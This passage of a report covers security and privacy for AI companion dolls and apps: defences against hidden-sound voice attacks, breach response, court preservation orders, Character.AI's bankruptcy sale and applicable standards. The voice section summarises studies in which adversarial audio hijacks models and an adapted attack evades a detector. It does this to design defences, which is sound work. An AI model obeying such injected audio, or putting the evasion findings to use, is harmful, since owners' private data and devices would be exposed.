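The operator should assume that some sound will eventually fool the model, and make sure that a fooled model can do little damage. This approach works for both speech designs and also works against unpublished attacks.

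#### List every consequence of speech

Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point where a tentative interpretation of speech turns into a saved record, a plan or a request that software can carry out. The operator can list each place in its code where this happens. The list should include indirect effects, such as a mood estimate that changes a motor's speed, and routine background work, such as writing a memory after the conversation ends.

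For an imaginary companion doll, the finished list might lead to these rules:

| Action | By voice? | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping speech or movement | Yes, for anyone | None |
| Ordinary conversation | Yes | None |
| Recalling intimate memories | Owner only | Owner's unlocked phone close by |
| Saving a memory | As a draft | Owner approves it in the app |
| Sending a message | As a draft | Owner sees the recipient and text, then taps to send |
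| Starting a motor | Only in a session the owner has opened | Button on the device |
| Changing the persona or safety settings | No | App only |
| Exporting or deleting the history | No | App only, with a new login |

A device should be less cautious about obeying "stop" than other commands, because stopping by mistake is an annoyance, but missing a real request to stop may be an assault. Engineers should also check that "stop" cancels any prepared action as well as the speech. Xu and colleagues treat these as separate decisions, so a device could fall silent and still send a message.

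#### Remove what speech does not need

Many abilities on the list will be conveniences that few owners would miss, and removing them is more reliable than guarding them. A doll that talks about its owner's day, for example, doesn't need to search the web, open files or change its own settings by voice.

The server has to enforce the removal. If the operator only leaves a tool out of the model's instructions, a manipulated model may still produce a request for it, and software that doesn't check requests may carry it out. The server should hold a list of the actions that a voice session may trigger and reject requests for any others.

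This makes the most important test simple, and it doesn't require creating a hidden sound. An engineer acts as a completely hijacked model and sends each forbidden request straight to a test server, where every request should fail. A further test uses ordinary speech, with a colleague or a recorded television programme asking for each action while the owner is talking. This shows how the model behaves but can't prove that it is safe. If the model passes 100 trials without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

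#### Confirm by another route

The owner should confirm any action that sends something off the device or is hard to undo, either with a tap on the phone or a button on the device. Voxtral Mini's tendency to ask before acting prevented some of the attacks in the April study, but the attack still succeeded in more than half of the trials. A confirmation that the server requires is stronger because the model can't skip it.

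A spoken "yes" is a poor confirmation because whoever supplied the order may also be able to supply the answer. The screen should show exactly what will happen. Most people would stop at "Send 'I had the test' to +44...", but "Send message?" leaves out the text and the recipient. Owners who have to approve everything will soon approve without reading, so the operator should reserve these prompts for a few serious actions. Someone who can't use a screen needs a physical button and a spoken description of the action.

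A hold-to-talk microphone button does not replace confirmation, because Liu and colleagues' attacks worked while the user was speaking.

#### Restrict memory to a recognised user

Models can't be relied on to withhold private information in their prompts, so the server should leave out anything the current speaker isn't allowed to hear. Until it recognises the owner, the server can run the companion in a guest mode that keeps the usual persona but leaves personal memories out of the prompt. A visitor can then have a friendly conversation with a model that has no private information to reveal.

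Wang and colleagues argue against relying on outside permission checks of this kind because they either require everyone to register or separate users from one another, which spoils an assistant that a household shares. The objection is fair for a kitchen speaker that keeps the family calendar. But a sexual or romantic companion stores confidences that its owner does not want to share with the household, so separating users is an advantage.

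The harder question is how to recognise the owner. Speaker recognition compares a voice with a stored sample, and it has several weaknesses:

- Similar voices confuse it. When Wang and colleagues used a similar-sounding voice, accuracy fell from 66% to 61% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 84% to 78% for a model they had trained for the task. Sisters, or a father and son, may pose this problem every day.
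- A recording or a cloned voice may pass. Liu and colleagues name both as limits of their own defence, and a companion company that keeps audio also stores the material for a clone.
- Someone else may be listening. The check can correctly identify the owner while a guest sits on the sofa and hears the reply.
- The stored sample is itself sensitive, and a person can't replace a stolen voice. It should stay on the device.

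Liu and colleagues tried to avoid using stored samples. Their filter separates overlapping voices and blocks the request if a second speaker seems to be saying something meaningful. It cut the average success rate of their ten types of attack from 49% to about 14%. It wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of legitimate requests with background noise from traffic, a bus, a station or a park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a small meeting room where several people were talking. At the 35% rate, an owner who made 50 requests a day to a companion would have 17 or 18 of them blocked. The filter would therefore suit someone who lives alone much better than a family with the television on.

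Voice is one useful sign of who is present, but it should not unlock intimate memories by itself. The owner's unlocked phone nearby is a better sign, although a partner may know the passcode. For the most sensitive memories, the companion can show its answer on the phone instead of saying it aloud.

#### Do not rely on telling the model to ignore orders

The easiest defence is a line in the system prompt that tells the model to obey only its owner. Chen and colleagues tried a fuller version, with examples of normal and hijacked requests. It lowered the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points for four of the six behaviours. Liu and colleagues tested two such defences on one model and found that they helped somewhat, but less than the filter. Both studies suggest that these defences are weak because the warning and the attack compete for influence over the same model.

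Asking the model to check its own answer did little better. In Chen and colleagues' tests, this caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal replies. Their most successful defence examined which parts of the input the model relied on and caught 93% of attacks. When they adjusted the attack to evade it, the detection rate dropped to 69%, and the attack lost little of its strength. This defence also needs access to the model's internals, which a wrapper usually does not have.

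Adding a warning to the prompt takes almost no effort, so an operator may as well include one. However, reviewers should not count it as a safeguard, and should assess what would happen with each action if the model ignored the warning.

#### Log what the server refuses

When the server rejects an action, it should record the time, the device, the action and the rule that blocked it. Like the access logs, this record should leave out what anyone said. The owner should be able to see these refusals in the app, because an entry such as "Tried to send a message at 21:14; blocked" may be the only sign that a sound got through to the model.

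The operator can also look for patterns across the fleet. One doll that tries to send a message may have misheard its owner, but if 400 dolls in different homes attempt the same forbidden action within the same minute, the likely cause is a broadcast or a faulty software update. The operator can then suspend that action on every doll while it finds the cause.

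## Handling a breach, a court order or the sale of the company

An operator that secures its servers, devices and voice channel can still lose control of the chats. An intruder may copy them, a court may order the operator to keep them, or a buyer may acquire them along with the business.

### The first hours of a breach

The operator's first task is to end the exposure by cutting off the open server, cancelling login tokens and replacing any leaked keys. Makers of companion hardware also have to check what a shutdown does to someone using the device. For example, taking the Cellmate's server offline would have left its wearers locked in.

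The next task is to preserve evidence. Engineers should suspend the automatic deletion of access logs and copy the logs and disks to a separate system before they wipe and rebuild a compromised machine. Wiping it first, as they often want to do, destroys the record of what the intruder did. The copy will probably contain chats, so it needs encryption, a short list of people who can open it, and a deletion date.

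The operator then has to establish whose chats an outsider could reach. If the access logs are complete, the operator can list the accounts whose chats the outsider read. If the logs have gaps, the operator should treat every reachable chat as exposed.

Offering the same help to everyone affected is safer than searching the exposed chats for words such as "affair" or "gay" so that staff can contact the most vulnerable users first. Such a search would create a list of the customers who are easiest to blackmail, in the middle of a breach.

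### Deadlines under European law

Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives an operator 72 hours to report a personal data breach to its data protection authority. The 72 hours start when the operator becomes aware of the breach, which European regulators take to mean reasonably certain that it has happened. The operator may submit an incomplete report and add details later, but must explain the delay if the report is late. Operators don't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk, but this exception would rarely cover readable intimate chats. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting the duty to high-risk breaches, so operators should check which version is in force.

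The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected products, has had separate reporting deadlines since 11 September 2026. Article 14 requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents affecting a product's security, to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Suppose a doll maker confirms at 9:00 on Tuesday, 12 January 2027 that an intruder has been using a flaw in its app to read customers' chats, and has a fix ready on 20 January. It would face these deadlines:

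| Deadline | What the maker must do | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, 13 January, 9:00 | Send an early warning about the flaw | Cyber Resilience Act, 24 hours |
| Friday, 15 January, 9:00 | Send a fuller notification about the flaw | Cyber Resilience Act, 72 hours |
| Friday, 15 January, 9:00 | Report the breach to the data protection authority | GDPR, 72 hours |
| Without undue delay | Tell users whom the breach puts at high risk | GDPR, Article 34 |
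| Wednesday, 3 February | Send a final report on the flaw | Cyber Resilience Act, 14 days after a fix is available |

If the event also counts as a severe incident, the maker must submit a final report on the incident within a month of its 72-hour notification, in this case by 15 February. The Act requires the maker to tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, how to protect themselves.

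The two laws can treat the same discovery differently. A flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it, so a well-meaning researcher's report does not by itself start the deadline for reporting an exploited flaw. It may still start the GDPR's 72-hour deadline, because an outsider has read personal data without permission. Imagime took 14 days to close its message queue after Cybernews reported it. If the GDPR applied and the first report made the company certain enough that a breach had occurred, the deadline passed 11 days before the leak stopped.

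Suppliers must tell the operator about a breach "without undue delay", but this sets no fixed number of hours, so a 24-hour deadline in the contract seems reasonable.

### A notice that reveals the secret

The GDPR requires a notice to affected users to describe the breach in plain language, with its likely consequences and a contact point. For a companion product, the notice itself can reveal the chats to the people the user most wants to hide them from. Anyone who picks up the phone could read "Your AI girlfriend chats may have been exposed" on the lock screen. A spouse may open a letter first, and a teenager's email account may be open on a parent's laptop.

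The operator should send breach notices with a neutral sender name and subject line, such as "Security notice about your account", and keep the product's name and the nature of the data out of the preview. Users can read the full details after logging in. The operator should agree on this format with its regulator in advance, because a first message that is too vague may not meet the legal requirement. Blackmailers and scammers also send vague messages with links, so the notice should tell users to open the app themselves instead of following a link.

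A page that tells anyone whether an email address was in the breach creates the same danger, since a suspicious partner can enter the user's address. A safer page shows the same response for every address and emails the result only to the address entered. The operator can also ask users at sign-up how they want to hear about security problems, and avoid sending letters unless they choose that option.

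Breaches are harder to handle when the account belongs to a child. A parent may have a legal right to know about the breach, but the notice does not have to repeat what the child said. For example, if a fourteen-year-old told a robot that he is gay, the notice should not reveal that to his family.

### Helping people at risk of blackmail

The notice should specify which data leaked. Criminals often send bulk threats after a publicised breach without having anyone's files. A user who knows that the leak contained email addresses but no chats can recognise the bluff. If the chats did leak, the operator should advise users to save any threats, contact the police and avoid paying.

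Users should be able to reach a trained person without first explaining what they confided. StopNCII creates a digital fingerprint of an intimate image on an adult's own device, and participating platforms use the fingerprint to block copies. Nothing comparable exists for text, because a blackmailer can retype a confession. People in countries that criminalise homosexuality, people with violent partners and performers who work under stage names may need help with physical safety. The operator should therefore agree referrals with specialist charities in advance.

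### When a court overrides deletion

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had used its articles to train models without permission. The newspaper wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that the chatbot reproduced its journalism. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. Until then, OpenAI had generally removed a chat from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it.

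The order affected people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. It covered ChatGPT's free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and developers who used OpenAI's programming interface without a zero-retention agreement. A companion app built on that interface could have deleted a conversation on schedule while OpenAI kept a copy for the court.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June 2025. The parties later agreed to end it, and OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats stopped on 26 September, although it had to keep what it had already set aside. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein affirmed that ruling on 5 January 2026. OpenAI objected that almost all of the conversations were irrelevant to the case. Removing names gives intimate chats limited protection, for the same reasons that apply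 to training data.

Short retention is still a good but incomplete defence. A company cannot preserve what it deleted before an order arrived, but a court can make it keep data it would otherwise discard. In 2007, a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a file-sharing search site, to keep visitor data that existed only briefly in its servers' memory. Keeping the history on the user's device, or encrypting it with a key only the user holds, leaves the operator with less to preserve.

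An operator ordered to preserve chats should ask the court to limit the order to certain dates, accounts or a sample. It should keep the preserved chats away from its live systems, bar staff from using them for anything except complying with the order, and tell users beside the delete button that deletion is on hold. It must also stop destroying the encryption keys for the records covered by the order.

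### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI's bankruptcy is the largest public test so far of what happens to companion chats when the company holding them fails. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). It had approached 28 potential buyers and received one unusable offer. Its banker blamed lawsuits and regulatory trouble (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*).

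On 12 October 2026 the company filed for Chapter 11, the American procedure in which a company deals with its debts under court supervision. It proposed selling or licensing substantially all its assets "free and clear" of other parties' claims, according to the court notice it reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Disney made an opening bid of $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, but not the app or the chats.

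#### What the company had told its users

Within days, attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia set out conditions for any buyer. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, quotes their filing on a therapist character that told testers "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

On 27 October the U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on selling personal data. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Trustee called Character.AI's privacy policy "ambiguous". The policy permitted the transfer of personal data if the company was sold, but Character.AI had updated it on 1 July, while it was already looking for a buyer. The Trustee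 wanted a record of the earlier versions and of how users had learned of the changes.

The date matters because section 363(b)(1) of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code looks to the policy in force when a company files for bankruptcy. If that policy prohibits transferring personal data to outsiders, the company can sell the data only in a way that fits the policy, or after an ombudsman has been appointed and the judge has held a hearing and approved the sale. A company that adds a sale clause before filing can argue that its policy did not prohibit the transfer. The Code's definition of personal data centres on names, addresses and other contact details and does not mention the contents of conversations, so those contents are covered most clearly when they are stored with contact details such as an email address.

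Character.AI argued that its policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon did not require an ombudsman but encouraged the company to consider one. The Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson to the role on 18 November.

#### The opening contract and the states' objection

On 14 November, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for the app, brand, models and user data, at $10 million plus some liabilities. The LLC's founders had registered it in Delaware the day before. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the signed contract, which required a court order allowing the chats to move without further consent and protecting the buyer from liability for conversations before the sale. Character.AI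 gave the buyer assurances about user consent and age checks, but these expired at closing, and the buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after the sale. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that an earlier template had also left out all nine of the states' conditions.

On 20 November the coalition, which had grown to 42 attorneys general, objected to the sale. The Illinois Attorney General's Office's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL CHALLENGES PLAN TO AUCTION OFF CHARACTER.AI USERS' PRIVATE CHATS* (2026) summarises their case. The sale covered more than 21 million U.S. accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The company had linked each chat to a profile and an IP address, and to a risk score for users it had flagged. Under the proposed terms the buyer could ignore deletion requests and resell the data, although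 Character.AI had told users in its policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." The states asked the court to reject the bidder and to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale.

They got part of what they wanted. Shannon accepted Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder, but only if the company revealed who was behind it. Character.AI named the New York investment firm Octave Advisors (Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

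#### The auction

Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. In its 2 December announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI denied that the deal was "a sale of user data to a data buyer" and said the data would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also said that under-18s' accounts and associated data would not transfer.

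As of 5 December the court had not approved the sale. Shannon was due to hear it on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to close around 31 December. It is unclear from the announcement whether the winning bid keeps the opening contract's terms on consent and liability.

Excluding minors' data is a real concession, but its value depends on how the company identifies minors. If a fifteen-year-old registered as an adult, their chats may transfer unless age checks caught the account. The announcement also leaves open whether Character.AI will delete the excluded data or keep it for the lawsuits and investigations.

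The sale also includes the company's models. Character.AI acknowledges in its documentation that it trains on users' interactions, and Jones argues that the court should find out how the company built its models before allowing their sale. The states cited two Federal Trade Commission orders as precedents. One, in 2022, required WW International and its Kurbo programme to destroy models built on data from children under 13. The other required the photo app Everalbum to destroy models built on biometric data collected through the app. Even if the sale excluded children's chats, the buyer could still receive a model trained on many of them. According to the states, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it keeps records of where each model's training data came from, so the ombudsman could check those records.

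### Creditors, continuing users and everyone else

Creditors have a legitimate interest in the sale. The auction more than tripled the opening bid, and each restriction on the data may lower what a buyer will pay. Strict conditions could also have left the company with no buyer, since few had shown interest before the bankruptcy.

Many users also want the sale. According to the Trustee's filing, the service had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it. Someone who has had a companion for several years would lose the relationship if the service closed, and a buyer that kept the characters but not their histories would save only part of it.

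The objection is that these users confided in a different company. They could judge Character.AI by its record, however poor, but the buyer did not exist until 13 November. The service loses millions of dollars a month, so the buyer will need to cut costs or earn more from users. The Consumer Federation of America warned the court that advertising firms and data brokers could exploit the chats, according to Rijo (2026) in *What the therapist bot heard*. Nobody has shown that Smirks and Pangs plans this, but the opening contract would not have prevented it.

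Experts and officials disagree about whether a buyer must follow the company's earlier privacy policy. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that the new owner would be bound by it unless users agreed to a change. The attorneys general read the proposed terms as freeing the buyer from that policy. The judge's order could settle the question by requiring the buyer to follow it.

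The nearest precedent is the sale of the genetic testing company 23andMe. In *Chrome Holding Co* (2025), a Missouri bankruptcy judge approved the sale after considering the privacy policy, an ombudsman's report and state laws requiring consent. But that buyer was a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder, and had promised to honour the existing policy and customers' right to delete their data. Smirks and Pangs has a shorter history, and has so far publicly committed to maintaining Character.AI's "high safety and privacy standards".

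The case for transferring chats by default is weakest for people who have left, because they gain nothing from continuity and bear the same risk as everyone else. Even if all 12 million monthly users were American and had one account each, 9 million of the 21 million U.S. accounts (43%) would have been inactive in a given month.

### Promises to make before a sale

A company has most freedom to protect users while it is solvent. Three promises would have changed the Character.AI case.

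#### Deletion on insolvency

An operator can promise to delete all chats if it fails, but American bankruptcy law often overrides terms that take property from a company because it has gone bankrupt. Deleting the chats just before filing for bankruptcy could also look like destroying assets or evidence. Families suing over a child's death may need logs that other users want erased.

A policy that always forbids transferring chats without the user's new consent probably has a better chance of holding up in bankruptcy, because under section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code the court looks to the policy already in force. Routine deletion works even better, because a company that has kept to a 30-day retention period for years has only the last month's messages to sell, plus whatever companion memory it stores. Chats needed for a lawsuit can go to an independent custodian who has no right to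 sell them.

#### Fresh consent

The buyer can take over the app and accounts at closing while the chats stay locked. When users next log in, they see who the new owner is and what it wants to do with the data, and choose whether to transfer, export or delete their history. The company deletes the chats of anyone who has not answered after, say, 90 days. Saubestre similarly proposes that customers should at least have to opt in to the sale of their data.

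This would protect inactive users without cutting off active ones, and seems the best available compromise. One weakness particular to companions is that a user who must click "agree" to see a partner again is not choosing very freely. The character should therefore remain available to people who refuse to transfer their old chats, and it should play no part in the request for consent.

#### Export

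Users should be able to download their chats, companion memory and the character's description in a format other software can read, and they should have that option long before any bankruptcy. The operator needs to confirm the user's identity before exporting anything, because the file would give an intruder the entire history.

A failing company also needs money set aside to keep the export page running. Judging by Character.AI's losses, a month of full service would cost creditors $8 million to $9 million. The company could spend far less by switching off the chatbots and keeping the stored files available for 60 days, since an export page does not have to run a language model.

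## Judging a product against security and privacy standards

An auditor can check many of the safeguards in the earlier sections against published standards and laws. Security standards cover passwords, updates and stored data, while privacy laws cover consent, deletion and the purposes data is used for. The main ones were not written for dolls that store intimate conversations, so a product can comply with several of them and still protect those logs poorly.

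### Security rules for devices

#### ETSI EN 303 645

ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things*, usually known as EN 303 645, sets baseline rules for household devices that connect to a network, including children's toys. Its 13 groups of security provisions include rules on default passwords, reports of flaws, updates and the deletion of user data. A separate chapter covers data protection. The standard also applies to a device's interactions with "associated services", such as its phone app and cloud storage.

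Makers follow ETSI's consumer IoT security standard voluntarily, according to *Consumer IoT*, a page from Germany's federal cybersecurity office, BSI. In 2021 ETSI counted 33 requirements and 35 recommendations in an earlier version. A maker could skip all the recommendations, about half of the provisions, and still follow the standard if it recorded its reasons.

The current text of the standard, OVE/Austrian Standards Institute's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), aims to stop "elementary attacks on fundamental design weaknesses". This aim is modest, but many of the public failures were elementary. Imagime left a message queue open, and Bondu let anyone with a Google account into its console.

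#### The EN 18031 series

Since 1 August 2025, EU law has required internet-connected radio equipment to protect networks and personal data, and to guard against fraud if it handles money. The rules cover a Bluetooth toy that reaches the internet through a phone. Makers can use the three-part standard EN 18031 to show compliance. Its second part deals with personal data, including data from toys and wearable devices.

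A maker that follows the standard can usually declare compliance itself. The European Commission withheld that option for some products, such as those that let the owner go without a password and toys without suitable parental controls. An outside body must assess these products.

#### The UK's PSTI regime

The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) regime has three main requirements. Each product needs a unique password or one that the user sets. The maker has to publish a contact for security reports and say when the sender can expect a reply. It also has to publish the minimum period for which it will supply security updates, but the law doesn't set how long that period must be, so it could be very short.

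These rules may not cover some sex toys, such as a Bluetooth vibrator that pairs with only one phone. For products that don't use internet protocols, the law's definition requires the ability to connect to at least two devices at once.

#### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) goes furthest. It covers most connected hardware and software sold in the EU, including companion apps that users download. It also covers remote processing that the maker designed and that the product needs in order to work, which should include a doll's cloud memory. A language model that another company developed and runs may fall outside this category, but the maker must still take care when adding outside components.

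The Act requires makers to limit data to what the product needs, control access to it and let users permanently remove all of it. They must also protect data, commands and settings against changes "not authorised by the user". An auditor could reasonably apply that phrase to an intruder who rewrites a robot's memory, as happened with Eiliko. Makers must fix flaws without delay and support a product for at least five years, or for its expected life if that is shorter.

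Most of these duties start on 11 December 2027, and the date applies to each unit, not to each model. A doll that enters the EU market in November 2027 is exempt from the design rules unless someone later modifies it substantially, while an identical doll that enters in January 2028 must meet them.

The reporting duties in the previous section already apply, even to products sold before the Act. The platform for these notifications is live, as Markovic reports in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). Each notification also goes to response teams in the other EU countries where the product is available, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026).

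Most makers will be able to declare conformity themselves. The Act puts internet-connected toys that speak or film in a stricter class, and their makers need an outside assessment unless they fully apply recognised standards. Adult dolls are not toys under EU toy law, so a children's robot may face a stricter check than a doll that stores its owner's sexual history.

An arousal sensor would probably not change this. The stricter class includes wearable health monitors, but tracking health is not a sex toy's core function, and core function determines a product's category under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025).

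According to the testing company Bureau Veritas, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025) will also require toy makers' safety assessments to consider, where appropriate, the health risks of digitally connected toys, including risks to mental health, from 1 August 2030.

#### NIST IR 8425

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes NIST IR 8425, a voluntary security profile for consumer devices. It lists outcomes such as access control, data protection and software updates, and applies them to the whole product, including its app and servers. The Federal Communications Commission chose it as the basis for a security label, the U.S. Cyber Trust Mark. The label's lead administrator, UL Solutions, withdrew in December 2025.

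### Rules for the data

#### European data protection law

The GDPR applies to a companion AI company anywhere in the world that offers its service to people in the EU. It requires data minimisation but sets no fixed retention period, so each company has to justify how long it keeps data. Article 9 prohibits the use of data about health, sex life or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. The most realistic exception for companion AI is explicit consent, which users do not give just by accepting general terms.

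The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted Article 9 broadly. In 2022 it ruled that the article covers information that reveals sexual orientation indirectly, such as the name of a spouse. In 2023 it ruled that a mixed dataset can fall under the article's prohibition if a company collects it as a whole and it contains even one sensitive item. An operator would therefore struggle to argue that only its sexually explicit chats need special treatment.

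Consent also leaves a gap for companions, because users can give it only for themselves. A man who tells a doll about his sister's abortion cannot consent on her behalf, and it is hard to see which other exception would let the company store what he said.

The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 advises regulators to treat an AI model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the chance of extracting people's data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. Developers need evidence for this, such as the results of extraction tests. If a company trained a model unlawfully and the model is not anonymous, later use of the model may be unlawful too. The opinion guides regulators and does not bind companies directly. It also does not cover the rules on specially protected data, the kind that companion logs contain.

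#### Action by the US Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair and deceptive practices, so a company can break the law by promising to delete chats and then keeping them, even where no rule requires deletion.

The FTC's rule on children's privacy is stricter. It covers services aimed at children under 13 and companies that know they have users that young. Recent amendments prohibit companies from keeping children's data indefinitely and require a written retention policy with a deletion timeframe. Companies also need separate parental consent before they disclose a child's data for purposes not integral to the service. When it adopted the amendments, the FTC stated that training AI is one of those purposes.

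In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how the companies use what people tell the chatbots. These orders gather information and set no standard for other companies.

#### Why medical privacy law rarely applies

HIPAA, the main US medical privacy law, covers information based on who holds it, not how private it is. It applies to health insurers, clearinghouses that process health data, most doctors and hospitals, and companies that handle patient data for any of them. If a woman tells both her doctor and a companion doll about a positive test, HIPAA protects the doctor's record but usually not the doll's, because the doll's maker belongs to none of these groups. A companion product could be covered if a hospital contracted with its maker to provide it to patients.

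Washington State's My Health My Data Act partly fills this gap. It protects health data held by ordinary companies, including sexual health information and health information that software infers from other data. A company needs consent to collect more than the requested service requires, and separate consent to share it. When a user asks for deletion, the company has up to six months to remove the data from backups. Users can sue over violations of the act.

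#### Companion chatbot laws

California's governor had signed SB 243, the state's companion chatbot law, by October 2025 (Governor of California, 2025). Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled. Operators also need protocols to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and to direct users to crisis services, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*. New York has required similar safeguards since November 2025. Neither law limits how long operators keep chats or restricts training on them.

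California added another package of laws for children in September 2026, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

### California's pause on AI toys

California will pause sales of AI chatbot toys from 1 January 2027. The law gives no start date, but under the state's constitution an ordinary law takes effect on the first 1 January after a 90-day waiting period. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) shows that the governor approved it on 10 September 2026, so the waiting period ends on 9 December. ToyNews Online's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) also gives 1 January as the start.

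The ban expires on 1 January 2031, which is consistent with the four-year moratorium described in *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, a press release from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. One passage of the release gives the age limit as 18, but the law applies to toys for children under 16.

The law prohibits making or selling a toy that includes a companion chatbot, or possessing one with intent to sell it. The ban does not cover adult dolls. Families can keep the toys they own, and the law does not require makers to delete or secure the conversations those toys have already recorded.

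A toy that doesn't remember past conversations might also fall outside the ban. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, and a maker could argue that a toy without memory cannot do this. If courts accepted that argument, makers would have an incentive to store less.

The table gives the position of each instrument in December 2026:

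| Instrument | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 303 645 | Nobody, unless a law or contract adopts it | Current version adopted September 2024 |
| EN 18031 | Nobody directly; makers use it to show compliance | Underlying EU rules apply since August 2025 |
| UK PSTI regime | Makers, importers and distributors | In force since 29 April 2024 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers, importers and distributors | Reporting applies; most other duties start 11 December 2027 |
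| NIST IR 8425 | Nobody; voluntary | Published September 2022 |
| GDPR | Companies in the EU or serving people there | In force since May 2018 |
| EDPB Opinion 28/2024 | Guides EU regulators | Adopted December 2024 |
| FTC children's rule | Services for under-13s, or with known users that young | Deadline for the amendments passed on 22 April 2026 |
| My Health My Data Act | Companies serving people in Washington State | In force since March 2024 |
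| California SB 243 | Companion chatbot operators with users in the state | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 867 | Makers and sellers of toys for under-16s | Starts 1 January 2027 |

### Eleven controls and the gaps between them

The next table compares these rules with the public failures described in earlier sections.

| Control | What existing rules demand | What is missing | Failure it could have prevented or limited |
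|---|---|---|---|
| Logins and access checks | EN 303 645 and PSTI: no shared default passwords. CRA: access control | A test that one customer cannot open another's records | Bondu's open console; Lovense's account flaw |
| Retention limit | GDPR: no longer than necessary. FTC children's rule: no indefinite storage | A maximum number of days | Bondu, by leaving fewer transcripts to expose |
| Deletion | CRA and EN 303 645: easy removal of user data | Specific tests for summaries, inferred facts and trained models | The audio file that Lovense's app left on phones |
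| Separate consent to training | GDPR: a legal ground, and usually explicit consent for sensitive data | A clear US rule for adults' chats | Iruda's use of private messages |
| Protected memory and prompts | CRA: no unauthorised changes to data or settings | Any mention of companion memory or system prompts | Eiliko's altered memory |
| Voice-channel limits | EN 303 645: validation of input data. CRA: fewer exposed interfaces | Tests with visitors' speech and hidden sounds | No public companion case |
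| Handling of reported flaws | PSTI: a published contact. CRA: repair without delay | Outside confirmation that a repair works | Lovense's login flaw, which survived a claimed fix |
| Support period | PSTI: a published period. CRA: usually five years | A duty to shut off unsafe old versions | Qiui's old server interface |
| Physical stop or release | CRA: basic functions available after an incident | A release that needs no phone or server | The Qiui Cellmate |
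| Independent audit | CRA: outside assessment for some products | Published results that cover servers and staff tools | Eiliko's exposed conversations |
| Deletion on insolvency | CRA: notice to users before a maker closes | A duty to delete chats or ask users again | Character.AI's plan to transfer chats |

The rules are most detailed about the device and least detailed about the features specific to a companion, such as its memory, prompts and trained model. Some of the failures may also have broken existing law. The GDPR, for example, requires security suited to the risk, which a message queue without a login would rarely provide. With a more specific standard, engineers would know exactly what to test and regulators could prove violations more easily.

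### What a standard for companion hardware could require

Some of these requirements exist in law or in other people's proposals. Numbers and tests without a cited source are inferences from the failures in the table.

The standard could set a maximum retention period where the law leaves the choice to companies. One option is the earlier schedule's 30 days for messages, plus another 30 for backups. An auditor would then run the invented-fact test 60 days after deleting the account.

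The standard could extend the FTC's idea of separate parental consent by requiring companies to ask adults separately before training on their conversations. People who refuse would get the same service. The standard should also specify the design of the consent screen, because a company could follow a vague rule and still use a manipulative screen. Rauh and colleagues recorded 87 cases in five companion apps where the design presented information manipulatively, for instance by making misleading claims or delaying key facts.

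The requirement to protect memory and prompts would build on the CRA's ban on unauthorised changes. To test it, the auditor would alter one memory and one line of the persona directly in a test database. The product would pass only if it rejected both changes and alerted the owner to the altered memory.

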